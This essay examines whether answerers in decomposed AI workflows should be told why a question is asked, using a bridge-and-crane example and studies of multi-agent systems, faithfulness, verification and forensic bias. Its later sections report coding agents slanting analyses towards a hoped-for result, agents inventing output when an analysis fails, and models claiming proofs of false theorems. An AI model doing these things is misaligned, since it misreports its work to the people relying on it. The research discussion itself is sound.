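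The surveyor looked up the unit because he could see that the question didn't specify one and he needed it to write down a weight. He has no similar reason to look for a crane, because "What is the bridge rated for?" reads like a complete question and the drawings contain a complete answer to it. An answerer who knows only the subquestion can't check whether it matches the asker's purpose, so he will look for a mismatch only if he already suspects one.

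The surveyor could read the question above his own every time. If that takes a minute and his time costs 60 an hour, each look costs 1. If one question in a thousand would lead to a loss of 47,000 unless he looked, looking every time saves an average of 47 per question. But he may never discover that looking is worthwhile. In the strict version of factored cognition, nobody tells him when a crane falls through a bridge, so every reply seems to him to have worked.

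If everyone had to open the question directly above their own, no one would need to suspect a problem first. But this rule would remove most of the savings, since everyone would have to read that question just as if the asker had sent it. It also would have been enough for the surveyor but not for the mechanic.

As with medical records, looking things up can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Ought also worried that a large tree would be hard to understand when nobody could read more than a small part of it. If people could already understand such a tree well by working in small pieces, the command might be much less necessary.

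### Working out why someone asked

Sometimes the wording of a question reveals its purpose. In a 1979 study, the psychologist Herbert Clark had researchers telephone liquor merchants and ask whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Some callers first said they wanted to buy bourbon, and others said they had $5 to spend. Merchants were more likely to give the exact price to callers who wanted bourbon, and just a yes or no to those who had mentioned the $5.

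Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Why do you ask?*, compared three mathematical models of how people choose their answers. (Stuhlmüller later gave the talk on factored cognition.) The literal answerer gives an answer that fits the question without trying to be informative about any particular part of it. The explicit answerer tries to be as informative as possible about the question as worded. The pragmatic answerer first estimates why the person asked, using Bayes' rule:

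*P*(*g* | *q*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *g*) × *P*(*g*)

Here *g* is a possible goal and *q* is the question. *P*(*g*) is how common that goal is among people who might ask, and *P*(*q* | *g*) is how likely someone with that goal is to ask this question. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the answerer works out the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 80% of the people who contact the surveyor about the bridge want to drive something over it, and the other 20% need the rating for an engineering calculation. Drivers usually describe their vehicle and ask if the bridge will take it, so only 10% of them ask, "What is the bridge rated for?" Among engineers, 60% do. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

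| Purpose | How common it is | Chance of asking in these words | Product | Probability, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving across | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Engineering calculation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The surveyor reasons soundly that the planner is probably an engineer, but she is a driver who phrases her question as an engineer would. If he answers only for the likelier purpose, he will say "44 tonnes" and she will send the crane across.

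The pragmatic answerer instead scores each reply by how well it would serve every goal, weighted by the goal's probability. If a reply counts as 1 for a goal it serves and 0 for one it doesn't, "44 tonnes" scores 0.6, "20 tonnes at the moment" scores 0.4, and "44 tonnes by design, but 20 at the moment" scores 1. The answerer therefore gives the combined reply unless the drawback of the extra words outweighs the benefit of serving both goals.

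Mentioning the limit would make sense even if the surveyor were 99% sure he was talking to an engineer. A 1% chance of saving 47,000 is worth 470, and the engineer can read the extra words in seconds. The model by Hawkins and colleagues leaves this out because it scores replies by how informative they are to the asker, not by what a mistake would cost her. An answerer who can't rule out a dangerous purpose should cover it even when he considers it unlikely.

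Covering several purposes doesn't help with a purpose the surveyor hasn't thought of. In the model, the asker and the answerer share a list of all possible goals, questions and answers. Any goal missing from the list has a probability of zero, and no question can raise that probability. If the surveyor has only drivers and engineers in mind, he won't mention that the bridge closes at noon for a cycle race, even though someone planning to watch the race might ask the same question.

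To test the models, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 125 people online for a guessing game, and excluded 11 of them. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were hidden behind four gates. The asker wanted to find one of them but could say only "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal". The answerer knew where all four animals were and could open one gate. When the asker said "dog", most people revealed the poodle, presumably because someone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's choices, compared with 0.80 for the explicit model.

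People can clearly reason this way, but the game made it unusually easy because they knew exactly which goals the asker might have and which questions she could ask. The surveyor knows neither. If he knew that the planner could have asked about a 40-tonne crane but didn't, he might infer that she didn't have one.

*Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) used more ordinary situations. In one, a customer asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Most people offered something similar, such as the iced coffee, and very few suggested the wine. A second experiment used the same options in two situations, so that a different option would suit the asker in each, and people changed what they offered to match.

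The researchers gave the same situations to GPT-3, sometimes with a worked example first. The table shows how often each reply offered only the most useful option, and how often it listed everything available:

| Who answered | Only the most useful option | Every option |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-3, with no example | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-3, with an explained example but no sample reply | 28% | 39% |
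| GPT-3, with an example and its reply | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-3, with an example, its reply and an explanation | 45% | 9% |

Many of the remaining replies named other suitable options or offered a different kind of help. GPT-3 seems to have needed the sample reply to learn not to list everything, but it may have learned little about purposes from it. The researchers always put the most useful option first in the list they gave the models, so a model could have done well by repeating the first item. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so these results don't show how well a modern helper would guess.

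When a question's purpose is uncertain, listing everything is sensible if there are only three drinks to list, but not if the answer would have to cover everything known about a bridge.

A confident guess is also hard to correct because the reply may not show that the answerer guessed. "44 tonnes" looks the same whether or not the surveyor considered lorries. If he wrote, "Assuming this is for a design calculation, 44 tonnes," the seven extra words would show the planner that he had misunderstood her, but she would still have to read them and act on them. Manam and Quinn's workers gained almost nothing from writing down their guesses unless someone confirmed or corrected them.

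### Copying the whole history

If the answerer had all the planner's information, he wouldn't have to guess. Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, made this argument for software agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. One of his two main principles is that agents should share the full record of what they have seen and done.

In his example, a lead agent is asked to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The agent tells one helper to make a moving background with green pipes and another to make a bird that moves up and down. The first helper builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. The lead agent then has to combine two pieces that don't belong together.

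Yan considered sending each helper the original request too, but thought this wouldn't be enough. In a real product, the user has usually said more during the conversation, and the lead agent may have read files before deciding how to divide the work. Any of these details could change what a subtask means. However, his example doesn't quite show that helpers need more than the request. A helper told that it was working on a copy of Flappy Bird would probably not have built a Mario background, so one sentence about the purpose might have prevented the first mistake without the full record.

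Even if two helpers have the full record and know exactly what the game is for, they can't see each other's choices while working at the same time, so the bird and the background may come out in different styles. At the time, Yan preferred to have a single agent do everything in order. For tasks too long to fit in the agent's context, he suggested training another model to compress the history into its important details and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right. As with a long brief, someone has to decide what the next agent will need.

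Yan made an exception for questions, and approved of how Claude Code worked in June 2025, when it used helpers mainly to answer well-defined questions and rarely to write code. But a well-defined question can still be the wrong one, as the planner's was.

Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) described some multi-agent arrangements that had started to work. They mostly keep one agent in charge of making changes, while others contribute advice or information. The arrangement closest to a full-history copy is a "smart friend", a stronger and more expensive model that the main agent can consult when it gets stuck. Cognition found that the main agent was bad at deciding what to send to the stronger model. If it sent only part of what it knew, the stronger model might lack something it needed, so a reasonable compromise was to send a copy of the main agent's whole context.

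Cognition also encouraged the main agent to ask broad questions, such as "what should I do?", and let the stronger model decide what mattered. The stronger model could then advise on things the main agent hadn't asked about. If the planner worked this way, she would send the surveyor all her notes and ask him how to get the crane to the site. He could then tell her about the temporary limit or the detour even if she hadn't thought to ask about either.

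The history can still have gaps. In one of Yan's examples, the answer depends on a file the main agent never opened. By default, the stronger model often made up a theory about the file. Cognition wanted the model to tell the main agent to read the file and come back, which is a form of asking back. Likewise, a complete copy of the planner's notes would not mention a county notice she had never seen.

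The first version didn't work well because the main model, Cognition's own SWE-1.5, wasn't good enough at choosing when to request help or what to request. Yan says pairing Claude with GPT brought real gains on the hardest problems, but he gives no figures and doesn't compare a full copy with a shorter message. In the closest controlled comparison, by Ruan and colleagues, helpers did no better with the whole history than with none.

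Not all of Cognition's products share history automatically, either. Devin can now manage other Devins by giving them parts of a large task, and Yan reports that managing agents act as if their helpers had information that only the manager has. He still considers it an open problem to pass on context without overwhelming the receiving agent. Cognition also found that its code reviewer did best with none of the coding agent's context.

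Copying a model's context to another model for advice may become more common. Yan notes that Anthropic has launched a similar feature in beta that lets smaller models consult larger ones.

### Cost, checking and mistaken questions

Which of the four methods to use depends partly on how the answerer could go wrong. The last column of this table is about the planner's other mistake, her pointless question to the mechanic about removing the crane's counterweight.

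| Method | Main cost | What a checker can inspect | Would it help the mechanic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking back | Waiting, and some of the asker's time | The exchange between asker and answerer | Yes, if he asks why she wants it removed |
| Looking it up | Reading time for those who look | Which questions the answerer opened | Yes, if he looks two levels up |
| Working it out | Thinking time | Nothing, unless the answerer writes down his guess | Perhaps not, since he may assume that she is loading the crane onto a trailer |
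| Copying the history | Reading all of it, often at every step | Everything the answerer received, but not what he noticed | Probably, if he spots the 20-tonne limit in her notes |

Letting answerers ask clarifying questions can take fewer tokens than sending everyone a brief. In the tree with 340 subquestions, 40-token briefs added 13,600 tokens. If a clarifying question and its reply take 60 tokens together, this approach uses fewer tokens as long as fewer than two-thirds of the answerers ask. If only one in ten asks, the total is 2,040 tokens. But the surveyor might not ask, because answerers do so only when their question looks unclear. A full history would reach him even if he didn't suspect anything was missing, but sending full histories uses far more tokens.

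The methods leave different records. If the software logs every pointer that an answerer opens, a checker can quickly see that the surveyor never read the question about the route, and she can send the work back even if she knows nothing about bridges. She couldn't learn this from the question and answer alone. With a full history, she would have to read the planner's notes herself to work out which parts the surveyor should have used.

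Software developers face a version of this problem when they review code written by agents. Cognition (2026) has promoted Agent Trace, which records how people and AI agents contributed to a piece of code. One suggested use is to show reviewers the full context in which an agent wrote a change, although the demonstrations use made-up data. A reviewer could use that record to judge whether the change served its purpose, if she had time to read it.

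When the question is mistaken, the answerer also needs to be willing to answer a different one. Hobbs and Robinson (1979), in *Why Ask?*, studied indirect answers in conversations about practical tasks. Some replies denied something that the question took for granted, and others addressed the asker's larger goal. The mechanic could deny the planner's assumption by saying that the crane will still be too heavy without its counterweight, or address the larger goal by telling the planner to take the detour. Hobbs and Robinson concluded that to answer appropriately, people need to know about the task, the roles of those involved and their goals.

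A full history gives the mechanic much of that knowledge, but it also contains the planner's reasons for wanting a lighter crane. If he finds them persuasive, he may accept her plan along with the facts. If he asks "Why do you want it off?", the planner has to explain her plan. She may start to answer "so that it weighs 32 tonnes" and remember that the limit on the sign is 20 tonnes.

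## When the answerer should not be told the purpose

The mechanic becomes less useful to the planner if reading her reasons persuades him to go along with her plan. The same could happen with the surveyor, who can guess once he knows about the crane that she hopes the bridge will hold, because crossing it would save her the detour. He could then please her without lying, for example by stopping his search when he finds the 44-tonne rating, or by deciding that the county's notice is probably out of date.

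Suppose that when the bridge won't hold, he says it will in a share *s* of cases. If she believes him, his advice is worth on average

0.6 × 3,000 − 0.4 × *s* × 47,000 = 1,800 − 18,800*s*

The advice becomes worthless when *s* reaches about 10%. But a surveyor who doesn't know about the crane leaves out the temporary limit, which costs a planner who trusts him an average of 2,900. So she should still tell him about the crane, unless he would falsely reassure her about more than a quarter of unsafe bridges.

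The planner may also want a second opinion on something she already believes. The chance that they are both wrong is

*P*(both wrong) = *P*(she is wrong) × *P*(he is wrong | she is wrong)

Suppose two surveyors would each pass one unsafe bridge in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will both pass one unsafe bridge in a hundred. If the second surveyor knows the first one's opinion and goes along with half of her mistakes, they will both pass one in twenty. Asking ten more surveyors who have all heard her opinion may not help much. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes a similar loss of independence in language models, which tend to build on the assumptions in a prompt.

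An answerer who sees only the subquestion doesn't know which answer the asker hopes for, so he can't slant his answer towards it. Isolating him therefore has a benefit to weigh against the losses it causes.

### Fresh contexts in 2023

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) measured both the benefit and the drawback of withholding the purpose. They wanted a model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and prompted it in three ways.

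In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text that includes the original question. In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context that contains nothing about the original question, and then combines the answers.

One test of faithfulness added a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so a reader of the reasoning couldn't see what caused any drop in accuracy. Another test inserted a mistake into the reasoning. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't been relying on that reasoning.

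| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | Final answers changed by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 9.2 points | 33.6% |

The last two methods both split the question and differ mainly in whether they use fresh contexts. Splitting alone gave no protection against the user's suggestion, while fresh contexts removed about two-thirds of the loss. Fresh contexts also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when the user made no suggestion. Some of that drop may come from lost context, since the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, then asked them again without fixing them.

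With a wrong suggestion, factored decomposition scored 72.6% and chain of thought 64.7%. Factored decomposition therefore does better overall if more than about 35% of questions come with a wrong suggestion and the rest come with none. It still lost 9.2 points when the suggestion was wrong, probably because the model saw the suggestion when it wrote the subquestions and combined the replies. Fresh contexts made little difference to a second kind of bias, created by making "A" the correct answer to every sample question.

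Later that year, *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to checking drafts. A model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. In the paper's example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answers Chicago.

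The researchers tried answering the checking questions with the draft in view and without it. These are their results for short biographies, on a score based on the share of facts that hold up:

| How the model checked its draft | Score |
|---|---|
| No check | 55.9 |
| Answering the questions with the draft in view | 60.8 |
| Answering each question without the draft | 63.7 |
| The same, then comparing each reply with the draft | 71.4 |

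Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the comparison added another 7.7. The comparison has to include the draft, so a method can keep the first answer independent and still bring the purpose back afterwards.

A checker with a fresh context is still not fully independent if it is a copy of the model that wrote the draft. If the model has learned something false, the draft and the check may both repeat it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism and notes that the problem is worse in specialised fields such as engineering.

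### Proving a statement and its opposite

Mathematicians can state a subquestion so precisely that the answerer can recognize an answer without knowing the question's purpose. But asking a model to prove something still reveals which result they hope for. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested models on theorems that researchers had altered to make them false. Models often tried to prove the false versions anyway, especially when they found the original problem hard, and no remedy the researchers tried eliminated this. The MathArena platform (2026), which tests newer models on false statements based on recent research papers, also reports that models frequently claim to have proved them.

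*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, the "cognitive well", in systems where one copy of a model writes proofs and another grades them. The writer keeps revising in response to the grader's comments until both accept a wrong proof. On 28 of 30 hard competition problems, an earlier system produced a proof that its grader gave full marks five times, and most of those proofs were completely wrong.

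One system looks for claims that an unfinished proof depends on. It removes each claim from the proof and sends it to a fresh copy of the model to prove, while another fresh copy tries to prove the opposite. If exactly one of them succeeds, the system stores the result as a proven fact for the next attempt. If both succeed or both fail, it records the claim as unsettled. Each copy is told what to prove, but because one is asked to prove the claim and the other to disprove it, the system as a whole doesn't favour either result.

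With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on those 30 problems, at about $9 each. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro it scored 55%, and a version without the stage that extracts and tests claims scored 34.3% on a generous token budget. That version lacks the extraction, the opposite claims and the fresh contexts, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the fresh contexts contributed.

A smaller experiment does isolate them. Dang and colleagues took 73 claims from a run with a Gemini 3 Flash model and had the system try to settle each one both alone and with the original problem and two earlier proof attempts attached. It settled 30 claims alone and 25 with the extra material.

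They stress that 20 of the 30 claims settled in isolation failed once the system saw the earlier attempts. But their counts imply that another 15 claims succeeded only when the system saw those attempts. If the extra material made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would happen about half the time. A claim counted as settled if the model's own grader accepted the proof, whether or not the proof was right. They also didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so any harm could have come from having more to read. The larger results make the idea plausible, but this comparison is only weak evidence for it.

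An odd result in the same paper shows how surrounding text can change a grader's standard. The earlier system submitted a proof that included an admission that it was incomplete, and its grader accepted the proof in 6 of 20 tries. When the researchers deleted the admission, the grader rejected the proof every time. They concluded that the admission led the grader to check only the partial results, which is the same fault a local check has, here caused by extra context.

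*MECA* (2026), a system for inventing mathematical conjectures, also sends a bare statement to one model to prove and to another to refute, without explaining how the statement arose. In both systems, only the part that chooses which statement to send has the purpose. A fresh copy can prove a claim without being told its purpose, but it can't judge whether the larger proof needs that claim.

### The same data with different hopes

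Data analysis gives a model far more freedom than a proof does. An analyst has to choose which people to include, what to adjust for, and which result to report, and many combinations of these choices are defensible.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Every run knew the hypothesis and used the same data. Some prompts added that the researcher believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws. Others told the model to select the results that fitted the hypothesis best. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that the data supported it:

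| What the prompt added | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| The researcher's belief | 5 | 4 |
| A request for supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The changes in the second row are small enough to be due to chance. Even in the third row, the models' estimates of the effect hardly changed. Claude Code mostly changed how it reached a verdict from the estimates. Without the request, 10 of its 20 conclusions cited a rule it had written down in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant. With the request, only 2 did.

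Telling the two models the hypothesis, which is the purpose of the analysis, didn't make them more likely to confirm it, but asking for a particular answer had that effect on one of them.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in the prompt could be enough to bias an agent's analysis. They gave agents opposing beliefs in one short paragraph and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report. On a question about immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. It was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents saw results and decided what to try next. The agents then tended to report an analysis that suited their belief.

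The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain why they disagree. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the estimates in a run, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one the agent chose. A planner who receives one figure is in the situation Miao and colleagues studied. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, so checking them one at a time would rarely have revealed the slant.

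Even if an asker doesn't say what result she hopes for, the model's own expectations can still bias its answer. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four models medical data in which an exposure caused throat cancer, and changed only the exposure's label. GLM-5.2 found harm in every run when the label was alcohol, but in only 12% of runs when it was a COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed this pattern too, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same yes-or-no conclusion whatever the label. An asker could hide the subject by calling it "exposure X", but then the model couldn't use what it knows about vaccines to spot a mistake in the data.

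Knowing the expected result can help. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), prompts that pushed Codex towards the published results raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 74.1%. But when an analysis couldn't be completed, both Codex and Claude Code filled the gaps with made-up output based on numbers in the published paper.

An asker who can't hide which result she hopes for may be able to measure how much that hope affects the answer. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes rerunning the agent and its analysis on random parts of the data to estimate how readily the agent picks an analysis because the result looks good. The asker can then use the estimate to correct the statistics. This takes many more runs, but the paper warns that an agent's caution doesn't guarantee that it will avoid selective reporting.

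### Fingerprint examiners

Forensic scientists have faced the same choice with human examiners. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Other examiners confirmed the match, knowing a colleague had already made it.

The psychologist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, used this mistake in an experiment published in 2006. They found five experienced examiners who had each declared a match between a pair of prints about five years earlier. A colleague showed each examiner the same pair again, said it was from the Mayfield case, and asked them to ignore that information when judging the prints. Only one still saw a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one couldn't decide. Five people are a small sample, and examiners sometimes contradict their earlier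 decisions even without a misleading story.

Fingerprint examiners should get less background than radiologists, who generally do better with clinical information. A patient's symptoms help a radiologist decide what to look for, but a suspect's confession doesn't change the ridges on a print. If the confession sways the examiner, the jury will count it twice, once as a confession and once as part of a fingerprint report that is supposed to be separate evidence. The examiner does need some background, such as whether the print came from glass or cloth, because the surface affects how the print looks.

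In 2015 Dror and several colleagues described a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print and compares the two. She may then revise her first analysis within limits, but she must record any change. This order makes her less likely to find features in a blurred mark just because she has seen them in a clear print. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the idea to other forensic work, ordering information by its relevance, objectivity and power to bias.

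### Criteria without the hoped-for answer

The planner could try a compromise, in which she sends her success criteria but hides the answer she wants. Instead of mentioning the crane, she might write:

> What will the lowest weight limit on the old bridge be tomorrow, in metric tonnes, and who set it? Please list any other restrictions on heavy vehicles.

The surveyor replies that the limit is 20 tonnes, and she compares this with 40 herself. He can't bias the figure towards 40 because he doesn't know that 40 matters. Alizadeh and colleagues' results support this division of work, since the models' estimates stayed stable while one model's verdicts changed.

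Dhuliawala and colleagues also found a small advantage for questions that don't contain the expected answer. A yes-or-no question such as "Will the bridge carry 40 tonnes?" does contain it. In a test on only 55 lists, 22% of the final entries were correct after open checking questions, compared with 19% after yes-or-no questions.

More precise criteria can reduce a slant without removing it. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate, the gap between its conclusions about alcohol and the vaccine fell from 88 percentage points to 72. When he also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, and so shouldn't be adjusted for, the gap fell to 54. Miao and colleagues still found a gap between agents with opposing beliefs after fixing the quantity in advance.

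Like any list of criteria, the new question covers only what the planner thought to ask about, so the surveyor may not mention that the bend after the bridge is too tight for a long crane.

The compromise fails in another way when the answer is a judgment. Suppose the county has posted no limit, and the surveyor has to estimate from a rusty girder whether the bridge will hold. The planner's brief includes the 94% threshold, so he knows she will cross if he answers 95% but not if he answers 93%. If his honest estimate is 90% and he raises it to 95%, she crosses at an expected cost of 5,000 instead of taking the detour for 3,000.

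She could ask the surveyor for his probability without telling him the threshold. The crane's weight would also reveal her purpose, so she could ask for the probability at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tonnes. He then wouldn't know which answer matters, but he would have to work out all five. Without the threshold, he also couldn't tell when he had done enough, so she would lose the time that sharing it would have saved.

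If she can't hide what she hopes for, she can at least encourage the cheaper mistake. A false warning costs her 3,000, while false reassurance costs 47,000. Telling the surveyor "If there's any real doubt, we'll take the detour" may make him too cautious, but it would take about sixteen false warnings to cost as much as one collapse.

The planner can adapt sequential unmasking by asking in two stages. She first asks the surveyor for the limit and records his reply. Then she tells him about the crane and asks whether anything else matters. If he first wrote "44 tonnes" and now adds the 20-tonne limit, he probably isn't adding it to please her, since it goes against her hopes. If his second reply is more encouraging than his first, she has a reason to check it.

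The second stage may come too late, though. Radiologists gained little from a patient's history when they read it after examining the image, and language models often stick to their early answers. With models, the planner can instead send the bare question to one fresh copy and the full brief to another. This requires a second answer, but neither copy has to revise an earlier one, and the planner can investigate if the two answers differ.

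### When to tell and when to withhold

Whether to tell the answerer the purpose depends on whether a different purpose would require a different answer, and on how much freedom the answerer has to favour one conclusion.

| Task | What to tell the answerer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding what matters in a large body of records | The purpose, in neutral words | The answerer can't select relevant facts without it |
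| Proving a mathematical claim | The claim to one copy and its opposite to another | The wording already settles what counts as a proof |
| Checking a fact in a draft | An open question, without the draft | The draft may lead the checker to repeat its mistakes |
| Comparing two fingerprints | How the mark was made, then the suspect's print, but not the detective's suspicions | Suspicions aren't evidence about the ridges |
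| Estimating an effect from data | The quantity and a fixed decision rule, but not the desired result | Many analyses are defensible, so a hope can decide which one gets reported |
| Deciding whether a plan will work | The whole plan | A missing step is visible only beside the goal |

The rusty girder is a harder case because both conditions apply. The surveyor needs to know about the crane, since its weight rests on a few axles, but the judgment is also loose enough for him to favour yes. For a decision like this, the planner could ask one surveyor to describe the girder's condition without telling him why, then give his description to a second surveyor who knows about the crane.
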